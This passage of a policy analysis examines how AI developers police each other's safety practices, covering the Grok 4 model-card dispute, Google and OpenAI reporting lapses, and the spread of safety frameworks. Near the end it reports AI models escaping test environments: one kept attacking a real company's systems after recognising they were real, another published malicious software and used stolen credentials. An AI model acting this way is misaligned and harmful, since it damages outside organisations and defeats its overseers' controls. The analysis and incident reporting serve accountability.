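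But "beneficial" here means beneficial to the developers, because the model measures social welfare by their average payoff. In a disaster, the careless developer loses its winnings and, in one version, its competitor loses something too, but the model includes no harm to the public. By that measure, a 30% chance of disaster counts as a risk worth taking. If an accident could kill bystanders, sanctions would be justified at risks much lower than 0.33, and the warning about over-regulation would be somewhat weaker.

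### Pledges backed by sanctions

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues looked for a way to punish carelessness only where it does harm. In their model, two developers can agree in advance to take precautions. A developer that signs and then cheats may be sanctioned, but one that openly declines to sign won't be. Developers willing to sign take precautions only if the other side signs too, although the safety results were similar when the researchers had them take precautions regardless.

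This sorted developers in the right way. At low risk, most of them declined to sign and moved fast. At intermediate risk, the most common strategy was to sign, keep the promise and punish cheats. At high risk, it was to be careful without signing. When sanctions were inefficient, some developers signed and cheated. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Han and colleagues call a developer that signs and keeps its word but never punishes cheats a second-order free rider. An outside institution removes this kind of free riding because competitors don't have to do the punishing.

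The AI companies' pledges only partly resemble this arrangement. A company chooses whether to sign, and a rival has firmer grounds for criticising a signatory than a company that never promised anything. But in the model, everyone can tell at once when a signatory has cheated and the sanction slows the cheater down, while the real pledges guarantee neither.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a different model to the White House accord of September 2026 and predicts that the accord will not slow the race. In that model, a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold, and even audits that made safety research more productive would lose 26–34% of their benefit because companies would respond to the lower risk by racing faster.

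### Cheap criticism

Public criticism is easier to carry out than the sanctions in these models. The researchers who criticised xAI in 2025 needed little more than a social media account, and their employers didn't have to slow down. A company may even benefit from accusing a rival if this wins over the rival's customers or recruits, or helps to bring in rules that suit the accuser. Second-order free riding is less of a problem when a company gains by punishing, because it has a selfish reason to do so.

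It is less clear whether criticism that is easy to make also hurts the target enough. Even if the careful developer loses nothing by punishing, it wins in the worked example only if the sanction takes slightly more than 0.5 off the corner-cutter's speed of 1.5, cancelling everything the rival gained by cutting corners. A week of bad press is unlikely to slow a large developer by a third.

Exposure alone doesn't help much in a short race either. In their 2019 model, Han and colleagues included a chance that a careless developer is found out and loses its market income for that round. Losing 2.4 in income means little to a company that expects a prize worth 150 per round. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and exposure becomes a serious threat, although the model's developers tend to be too careful already in such long races. How much an accusation hurts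 therefore depends partly on how close the company thinks it is to a decisive lead. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research.

Criticism might do more by discouraging others. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) studied a general cooperation game in which punishers can advertise what they have done. Without advertising, punishment raised cooperation only if it lowered the offender's payoff by more than three times as much as the punisher's. When advertising lowered payoffs only slightly, close to half the players cooperated, even if punishing lowered the punisher's payoff more than the offender's.

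Punishing can pay because some would-be cheats behave well towards known punishers and go on cheating everyone else, so a punisher gets better treatment than a free rider. This part of the result doesn't transfer well to AI safety, because a developer can't limit its caution to the competitors that punish it. If it tests its next model properly after a public dispute, the companies that said nothing benefit as much as the one that complained.

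Criticizing a rival is also weak evidence that a company cares about safety, because it requires little sacrifice. A costly signal is an action that shows sincerity because an insincere company would not find it worth the sacrifice. An accusation that requires no sacrifice and may bring in customers is not a costly signal, since a company that didn't care about safety would also have reason to make it. In the 2020 race model, only careful developers punish rivals, and only for unsafe conduct, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that a real company might also slow a competitor down just to get ahead.

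*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) helps show why credibility matters. In its model, users decide whether to adopt an AI product after consulting media that judge its developer correctly with probability q. If every user follows such media, a safe developer wins a user with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Under the model's payoffs, safety is then worth its cost only if 2q − 1 is greater than that cost as a fraction of what a user's adoption is worth. If safety costs a quarter of that value, the media have to be right more than 62.5% of the time. If they are right only half the time, safety never pays, however much coverage there is. Safe development also collapsed in the model when good information cost users too much.

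Competitors' accusations probably range from easy to hard to verify. Anyone can confirm within minutes that a system card is missing, so the critic's motive hardly matters. If a company says that a rival's security is poor or that the rival's internal tests are a sham, listeners mostly have to rely on the company's word, which they have good reason to doubt because the company may benefit from discrediting its rival.

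### Reasons to keep quiet

Criticizing a rival may not be worthwhile even when it requires no sacrifice. The most direct testimony about why comes from Boaz Barak, who admitted that he had been reluctant to post about Grok, evidently because he worried that people would mistake a safety complaint for a commercial one. He is only one researcher, and a company's management may see things differently.

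Contracts are another documented obstacle. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that OpenAI removed its non-disparagement clauses for departing employees after an investigation by Vox. Some of the employees bound by those clauses could be working for competitors, where they would know OpenAI's practices better than their coworkers do. It is a reasonable guess that the clauses prevented some criticism by rivals.

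The other reasons are inferred. A critic's own lapses are often on record, like OpenAI's late system card for Deep Research, and it can expect to hear about them if it attacks a rival on the same point. It would make sense for companies to avoid subjects on which they are weak, but outsiders can't tell from silence alone whether a company has something to hide, noticed nothing, or had other things to do.

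A developer accused by a rival could retaliate by buying access to the rival's models, running its own tests and publishing the worst results. In the 2020 race model, a sanctioned developer slows down and does nothing in return. If it could retaliate, the punisher would stand to lose more, and a small developer might hesitate to criticise a much larger one.

If the public would blame the whole industry for one company's accident, every developer has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. It also has a reason to complain in private, as operators of nuclear power stations have tended to do, because a public dispute may damage trust in all of them. Concern for their shared reputation could therefore lead developers to monitor each other a lot while outsiders hear very little about it.

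Finally, the companies need each other's cooperation to keep their promises to share safety information and meet on standards, as they did to run the joint tests of 2025. A company that denounces a partner may find it less forthcoming the next time. The need for cooperation is documented, but the idea that fear of losing it keeps anyone quiet is again an inference. Han and colleagues suggest refusing to share or collaborate as one sanction, but a company that cuts off a careless rival also loses any warnings that rival would have passed on.

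## Public accusations between developers and what followed

In July 2025, staff at two competitors publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, and xAI published one in August. The timing suggests that rival monitoring worked, but other people were also pressing xAI and new laws were on the way. The documents xAI published also disappointed people who read them closely.

### The dispute over Grok 4

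xAI released Grok 4 in early July 2025, at about the time that an earlier version of the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for those remarks. Journalists were therefore already writing about Grok when safety researchers at other companies pointed out that the new model had no system card.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, Barak complained in his posts that xAI had published no system card and nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities. He also said that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He thought Grok's "companion mode" amplified the emotional dependence that chatbots already cause.

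Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release of Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. According to Nolan, Marks also complained that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering political questions, a behavior xAI had not documented.

Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor and described emotional dependence as a problem that "we" currently have. Marks granted that Google and OpenAI "have issues" with their own safety reporting, but argued that they at least test their models before release and record the results. This was a little generous to OpenAI, which had decided three months earlier not to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1. According to Al-Sibai, Barak also named DeepSeek among the developers that customarily publish cards, although DeepSeek's report on R1 had no safety evaluations. These comparisons made industry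 practice sound more uniform than it was, but the complaint about xAI holds without them.

Marks had claimed that xAI had published no safety results, which anyone could confirm, and that it did nothing to assess safety before release, which only xAI could know. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, responded only to the second claim. He wrote on X that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether it had a card or would publish one.

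Hendrycks was an odd person to defend xAI. According to SCAI's April 2025 contributor profile, *Dan Hendrycks*, he held the advisory role independently, for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. He had little financial reason to protect the company, but he was not its spokesman either.

Barak's complaint about Grok's answers was easier to settle without relying on a competitor's word, since anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about chemical weapons. An anonymous researcher on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, did so and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". The watchdog AI Lab Watch, which sells no model, later reached the same conclusion about the July version.

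xAI did act quickly on the model's more embarrassing habits. It acknowledged that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions when a user asked what it thought, and that it searched the web for its own surname and came back with the "MechaHitler" joke. The company rewrote the model's standing instructions and published the details. The card took several weeks longer.

### What xAI published in August

xAI dated its first model card 20 August 2025 and released it together with a safety framework, which it called a Risk Management Framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* is the most detailed criticism of the pair, and the title gives the verdict.

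The framework's test for loss of control drew the harshest comments. xAI would consider a model acceptable for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, which measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same question without the role. If the two answers differ, they count the first as a lie.

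AI Lab Watch had three objections to this. First, a model that tells a tourist the truth about mammoths may still pursue aims of its own, and one that notices it is being tested can behave well until release. Second, the limit is very loose, because answers that aren't lies needn't be honest. An older model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in only 14%, and evaded the question or did something else in the rest. Third, training a model to do well on one benchmark makes the score less informative.

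xAI wrote that its security was good enough to stop a motivated criminal group or other non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information, but gave no evidence. AI Lab Watch found the claim implausible, and noted that on the day xAI made it, the press reported that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later, Musk said that an engineer had taken all of the company's code.

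xAI reported in the card that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so its safety there depended on safeguards. It also reported that, with those safeguards, the model answered only 0 or 1% of harmful queries, even when testers tried to trick it. On AgentHarm, a separate test of harmful tasks, the figure was 14%. The company had apparently not hired or assigned anyone to attack the safeguards persistently, as a real user might. About a week after the card appeared, AI Lab Watch found that Grok still complied with a plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent, though Grok refused about a week after that.

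The first version of the card named Britain's AI Security Institute as an outside tester and summarised its finding that, without safeguards, Grok 4 could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much as other frontier models could. Within two days, xAI removed the institute's name and the summary without announcing the change. It kept the claim that third-party testing had found Grok 4 less capable at hacking than a human professional. AI Lab Watch didn't know why xAI made the edit. The institute may not have agreed to the wording, but that is a guess.

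The tests in the first version give some support to Hendrycks, since they suggest that xAI had more to report than it published in July. They don't settle his dispute with Marks, because a card from August is poor evidence of what xAI had finished before its release in early July.

xAI's August framework was weaker in one respect than the draft xAI had issued about six months earlier, because the company dropped the draft's numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

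### Grok's documentation since then

xAI's written safety framework gave critics a standard to hold the company to. Shortly after publishing it, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated the framework, according to xAI's own documents. Drew credits the finding to the watchdog AI Lab Watch, not to a competitor.

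xAI has continued to publish cards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, covers the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies in the model's behaviour, and capabilities that could serve both good and harmful ends. The company described the testing as largely similar to Grok 4's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, is built around malicious use and loss of control, and also reports on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation.

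The framework changed between those two cards. xAI (2025) states in the 30 December 2025 edition that its policy complies with SB 53, the California law that took effect days later. xAI (2026) issued another edition, effective 30 June.

The cards then changed in emphasis. By this time the company was part of SpaceX and traded as SpaceXAI. Musk announced that Grok 4.5 would reach the public on 9 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). In that model's card, SpaceXAI says the document's primary purpose is to detail what the model can do, so that people know where it is useful, and that the company does not restrict the model in any legitimate use. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the next release in August. The Grok 4.6 card has the same stated purpose, but in it SpaceXAI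 also lists the safety subjects it documents, including hacking, biology, resistance to jailbreaks and mental health. Grok 4.7 came out in September, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).

xAI now claims on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed card, with safety evaluations, for each of its frontier models. It could not truthfully have said this in July 2025. But the documents have shifted from safety to mainly capability, a change that someone who checks only whether a card exists would miss.

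An outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, credits xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with fuller safety frameworks, but finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Whether the criticism caused the change

The timing suggests that the critics influenced xAI. The company had released Grok 3 without a model card, and the Future of Life Institute still found none in July 2025. Nolan's article on Grok 4 appeared on 17 July, and xAI published its first model card 34 days later.

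xAI had promised a framework at Seoul in 2024, and its draft promised an updated version within three months, but the update took six. The company was already late when Barak and Marks wrote, and neither had mainly asked for a framework. It could have answered them by publishing test results alone. Releasing the framework with the results suggests that xAI was at least partly catching up on an old obligation, not only responding to criticism.

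Press coverage is hard to separate from the criticism in this case, although it is often offered as a competing explanation in similar ones. Al-Sibai built an article on posts by both researchers, and Nolan quoted Marks. The researchers gave reporters an expert judgement to quote, which the articles then brought to readers. But the "MechaHitler" affair would have drawn reporters to xAI even without the criticism, and some would surely have asked about safety tests.

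xAI may also have been preparing for new laws. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to newly released general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, less than three weeks before xAI published its Grok 4 model card. California's legislature was considering SB 53, which the governor signed in late September. Grok 4 came out too early for either law to require the card in August, but a company that expects to need such documents soon has a reason to start producing them.

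The law explains xAI's later record better than the criticism does. xAI nearly said so itself when it wrote compliance with SB 53 into the opening of its December framework. The Future of Life Institute likewise links the industry's fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. The Grok 4.1 card came out after the governor signed SB 53 but before the law took effect, so it could be a lasting result of the criticism or early preparation for the law.

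xAI may also have faced pressure from inside the company. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired Kim for raising safety concerns. According to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, Kim claims to have repeatedly criticised xAI for failing to put safety first while developing Grok. These are one side's allegations, and the companies had not commented at the time. If they are true, managers were hearing similar complaints from their own staff, and the firing suggests they did not welcome them.

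Competitors' criticism probably hastened the first card. It is less likely that it did much to shape the framework or to make the company keep publishing cards. A reader could reasonably give more weight to the Hitler scandal than to the criticism from Barak and Marks. The company published the document its critics demanded, but clearly not of the quality they wanted.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

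A few months before Grok 4, Google released a leading model without a card, and there journalists, a policy expert and eventually politicians did most of the complaining. The case gives a rough idea of what happens without much help from rivals. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, sets out much of the chronology:

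- On 25 March 2025, Google made an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone, free of charge, with no information about safety tests.
- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental.
- On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn reported in Fortune that the missing card appeared to break Google's promises, including a voluntary code that it had accepted after a meeting of the G7 countries in 2023.
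- On 16 April, Google released a "preview" version, which PauseAI considers essentially the same model, and published a card.
- On 28 April, it added to the card that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them.
- In late June, it published a longer report.
- On 29 August, Fortune reported an open letter from 60 British lawmakers accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

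Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to all Google users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He also worried about Google's plan to publish one full report per model family, because versions adapted for tasks such as cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original.

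Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Its defence relied on labelling the model "experimental" and a "preview", but those labels became less credible as Google offered the model to college students across the United States.

PauseAI worded its accusation fairly carefully. It argued that Google had violated the *spirit* of its promise to assess risks before deployment, by publishing so late and by leaving outside tests out of its first report. It said Google had "explicitly" violated its promise to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. The second charge is stronger, because Google had promised to explain this and then declined to answer when Nolan and Kahn asked about the British institute.

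Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gains access to a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and give the dates of their work. The first request was aimed at the "preview" defence. In the statement that Nolan quotes, Google agreed to none of these requests and maintained that it was keeping its commitments. It added that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Reporters had asked for this information in April, but Google did not disclose it until nearly five months later, after 60 politicians had intervened.

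Outside pressure may not have produced the card. Google told Fortune on 2 April, a week before Fortune's first critical article, that a card was coming, so it might have come out in April anyway. The naming of the institute is better evidence of influence, since it came in direct reply to the letter.

Google took 22 days to publish a model card, and xAI took about six weeks. This weakens the idea that only a competitor's accusation can move a developer. It doesn't show that outsiders are better than rivals at getting developers to publish, because Google had published model cards before and xAI had not. Some competitors were also badly placed to complain that spring. OpenAI, for example, was about to omit a report of its own.

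### OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would publish no safety report, because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

Kahn and Nolan objected to this argument, noting that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks, which the company judged to be below the level that would have prevented a release. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether its risks exceeded that level.

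Critics would still have struggled to prove that OpenAI had broken its word. The 2023 White House commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's best, and OpenAI had a decent case that GPT-4.1 was not one. That argument fits the text of the commitments better than Google's claim that its release was not a real release. OpenAI's position also changed less than Google's. Nolan was still citing OpenAI's decision in August, with no sign that the company had changed its mind.

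The public learned something about GPT-4.1's safety that month from a competitor, Anthropic, which had included the model in the joint tests of 2025. OpenAI had agreed to the tests, so nobody had to accuse it of anything for Anthropic to supply some of the evidence that a system card would normally contain.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The joint tests had dealt with particular safeguards, such as resistance to jailbreaks. In 2026, people at OpenAI criticised Anthropic in much more general terms. In June, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called Anthropic's governance untested. That may be a fair worry about any company that has yet to face a real conflict between profit and safety, but it does not show that Anthropic broke a promise, and Anthropic could not have fixed the problem by publishing a document the next day.

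On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer at the New York Times's DealBook Summit asked Sam Altman about Anthropic's safety practices. Altman replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, adds that Altman then called the race between developers "a bad thing" and asked for more caution.

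Altman's words were milder than the headline, which makes them look like an attack. He had not raised the subject, named no lapse, and professed the same ignorance about both companies. The timing still invites suspicion, since doubts about Anthropic's safety on the eve of its listing might suit OpenAI. If his answer was sincere, the head of one leading developer could not tell whether another's work was safe, despite having every reason to study it. The embedded assessors that OpenAI had announced two days earlier would not have helped him answer, because they report only on OpenAI.

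### The MisAnthropic Statement

On the same day, *The MisAnthropic Statement* attacked Anthropic much more bluntly, declaring that the company "is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI systems that improve themselves while warning that such systems could escape human control. It also accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation in its own interest.

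In its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described itself as joining a "rare coalition". Six days later, however, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

The site lists an unusual mix of people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, several campaigners for a pause in AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some had commercial ties to the field, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs River AI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. But nobody listed gives OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI as a current employer, so this was mostly a campaign by outsiders, with a few people from the industry.

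In July 2025 Hendrycks defended xAI when it published nothing, and 16 months later he led a campaign against Anthropic, whose cards were far more detailed. It is unclear whether he still advised xAI by then, because the statement lists him only as executive director of CAIS. Even when he was certainly an adviser, he had no equity in xAI. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had called for a pause in training frontier models generally, which would also stop xAI. Still, readers of the statement might have liked to know about his connection to xAI, past or present.

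Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the charges in CAIS's announcement. One specific charge is that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, by dropping its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. Readers can check this by comparing the two versions of the policy. The Future of Life Institute also recommended in July that Anthropic reverse changes in version 3.0 of the policy, but this is not quite independent support, because the institute's chair and president both signed the statement.

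If CAIS describes the change correctly, it matters, because a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do is among the most demanding a developer can make. Revising a promise is still a different offence from breaking one in force. xAI released a coding model that, by Drew's account, violated a policy it had just adopted, whereas Anthropic rewrote its policy. A company that revises its commitments before they become inconvenient may never breach one, which is a good reason for critics to watch revisions as closely as violations. The complaint about lobbying is separate and depends on whether the rules Anthropic favours serve the public or itself.

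The rest is mainly about character. No test could show that a company is making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", and no single document from Anthropic would refute the charge. The signatories acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singled it out because it presents itself as the safe one. This reasoning has some merit, because a false reputation for safety could mislead investors and regulators. But the approach also penalises a developer for making promises, since a company that never offered to pause can't be accused of withdrawing the offer.

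The statement does not seem to have worried investors much. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering on record. It might have raised more without the statement, but there is no way to know.

### Checkable charges and attacks on character

The table puts the main accusations side by side. "Not established" means that it is unclear whether or how the company replied.

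| Accuser | Accused | Promise at issue | Reply | Observed change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barak and Marks, July 2025 | xAI, over Grok 4 | Industry practice of publishing a card; Seoul pledge to report capabilities and limits | Hendrycks: xAI had run tests. xAI did not answer Fortune | First card and a new framework on 20 August; cards for later models |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | xAI, over Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI's own framework | Not established | New framework in December, written to comply with SB 53 |
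| Journalists and Bankston, April 2025 | Google, over Gemini 2.5 Pro | White House and Seoul pledges on reporting | Breach claim "inaccurate"; fuller report to follow | Six-page card in April; longer report in June |
| PauseAI and 60 British lawmakers, August 2025 | Google, over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seoul pledge to explain the part played by outside assessors | Google was keeping its commitments | Google named the British institute as a tester |
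| Journalists, April 2025 | OpenAI, over GPT-4.1 | White House pledge on reporting | "Not a frontier model" | None reported by August |
| Altman, November 2026 | Anthropic | None named | Not established | Too soon to judge |
| CAIS and other signatories, November 2026 | Anthropic | Earlier commitments to pause | Not established | Share offering went ahead; otherwise too soon to judge |

The most visible changes followed when the accuser named something missing that the company could supply. Google and xAI each denied or ignored the accusation of bad faith, then produced the missing document. Companies probably find it easier to give way like this because they don't have to admit anything. Altman's remark and most of the MisAnthropic Statement gave Anthropic no similar way to concede.

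This doesn't prove that specific accusations work better. They are often about paperwork, which is easier for a developer to supply than a slower release or a real improvement in security. Paperwork is also easy to see from outside. If Anthropic responded to the attacks on its character by quietly tightening its internal procedures, that change would not appear in the last column.

Accusers sometimes combine judgements of character with claims that can be checked. Marks's "reckless" is a judgement of character, but he attached it to a fact that anyone could verify. The signatories included a checkable claim about the scaling policy in a general denunciation. Readers can accept the facts in such accusations without accepting the judgements. Problems arise when the accuser claims more than the facts support. Marks went from the missing documentation to the charge that xAI did nothing to assess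 safety before release, which gave Hendrycks an easy reply.

Seven accusations against four companies are a weak basis for any general rule, and they are not a random sample. Journalists tend to write about famous companies and disputes with quotable participants. Private complaints between safety teams, successful or not, and lapses that no one noticed are missing from the public record. Only the Grok 4 dispute had competitors' staff at its centre and a clear promise or practice at issue, so nearly all the evidence about the effect of rivals' accusations comes from a dispute with one company over one summer.

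A better test would start from the releases rather than the accusations. It would list every major model released without a model card, record who complained, if anyone, and count the days until a card appeared. The cases here suggest the delays would vary widely. The card took about three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about six for Grok 4, while Grok 3 still had none when its successor came out.

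## Copying rivals' safeguards and matching their lapses

Developers also react to each other when nobody makes an accusation. A company may copy a safeguard that works for a competitor, or notice that a rival has skipped one and conclude that it can skip it too. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 includes some procedures that follow Anthropic's, and it also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor neglects its own.

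### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei has long described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". He restated it in an October 2026 reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic can push other developers towards higher standards by proving that a company can develop AI with care. He added that this works much better if the company setting the example is at the frontier.

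One developer's example could raise safety standards at others. A developer can hardly call a precaution impractical when a competitor with a leading model already takes it, and customers, staff and officials can ask why it doesn't do the same. Anthropic's argument for being at the frontier needs more scrutiny, because it gives the company a safety reason to build the most capable models it can, which is also very profitable. If rivals don't follow its example, the strategy mainly adds another fast competitor to the race.

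### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks make a good test, because Anthropic published one first and its competitors came later. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an unsigned blog post, gives the dates of the three earliest. Governments were active over the same period:

- **September 2023:** Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **November 2023:** Britain held an AI summit, having encouraged developers to publish their safety policies beforehand.
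- **December 2023:** OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promised at Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit.
- **Early 2025:** Meta published a framework and xAI a draft, around the time of that summit in Paris.

This order fits Amodei's argument, but it would look much the same if governments had been the main influence. OpenAI published its safety policy within three months of Anthropic's, well before the Seoul pledge, although the British government had been encouraging both companies. Meta and xAI published theirs only after they had promised to do so by a deadline.

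The details of the frameworks are better evidence of imitation than their dates. OpenAI bases its decisions on two internal reports, one on what a model can do and one on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its adoption of these reports "parallels" Anthropic's updated policy. A government deadline might explain why OpenAI had a framework, but it is unlikely to explain why OpenAI organised its decisions around the same two reports as a competitor.

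In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to inform its criteria for which dangers to track. Meta had one of the weaker safety records among the large American developers, so useful ideas didn't come only from the company with the strongest record. Anthropic didn't invent the whole approach either. In a later governance document, OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks could therefore have resembled each other somewhat even if neither company had read the other's.

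Shared staff are another possible explanation. The AI Downside attributes part of the resemblance to a small pool of safety researchers who move between the companies. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI, and in February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro left safety research at Anthropic to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, VKTR reported. Scandinaro's move came more than two years after OpenAI's first framework, so it can only have influenced later versions.

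More recently, the law has become a stronger influence. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic already had a similar compliance document, which Calvin complained was weaker than Anthropic's main policy and did not bind the company's internal use of models at all. OpenAI may have copied the idea, but more likely both companies were responding to the same laws.

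Rivals' example and public promises did not lead every developer to publish a full framework. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were among the first signatories at Seoul. More than two years later, reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still advising both to publish one.

Anthropic's example probably shaped OpenAI's framework and may have brought it forward. The Seoul deadline better explains the timing of Meta's and xAI's frameworks. But a framework is fairly easy to copy, and whether a company acts on it matters more. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under its policy. According to The AI Downside, no developer had publicly done this before. OpenAI took a comparable step in 2026 with Astra, the first model it judged to have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this rating required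 stronger safeguards.

### The search that OpenAI's disclosure set off

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. In response, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents two days later.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company identified three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. In each incident, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

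- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further in.
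- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the first day of the search, found all three incidents on the second and published them on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic says explicitly that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, so the cause is much clearer here than in the dispute over Grok 4. The disclosure showed Anthropic exactly what to look for. It probably also made silence riskier, since anyone who later found the incidents could have asked why Anthropic hadn't looked. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. Meta also disclosed that its models had reached beyond their test environments, although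 it is unclear whether a competitor's example influenced that disclosure.

The episode reflects less well on Anthropic's own monitoring. The first incident was about three months old, and Anthropic might never have found it without a rival's bad news. Anthropic also compared itself favourably with OpenAI, pointing out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while Claude had used an open connection. It called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it did not believe the incidents were operational issues alone, and admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

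### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's clause on competitors, under the heading "Marginal risk", covers cases where a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". For example, if a rival releases a model with hardly any safeguards that can help someone make a biological weapon, a person who wants such a weapon will use that model. OpenAI's strict safeguards then prevent less harm than before.

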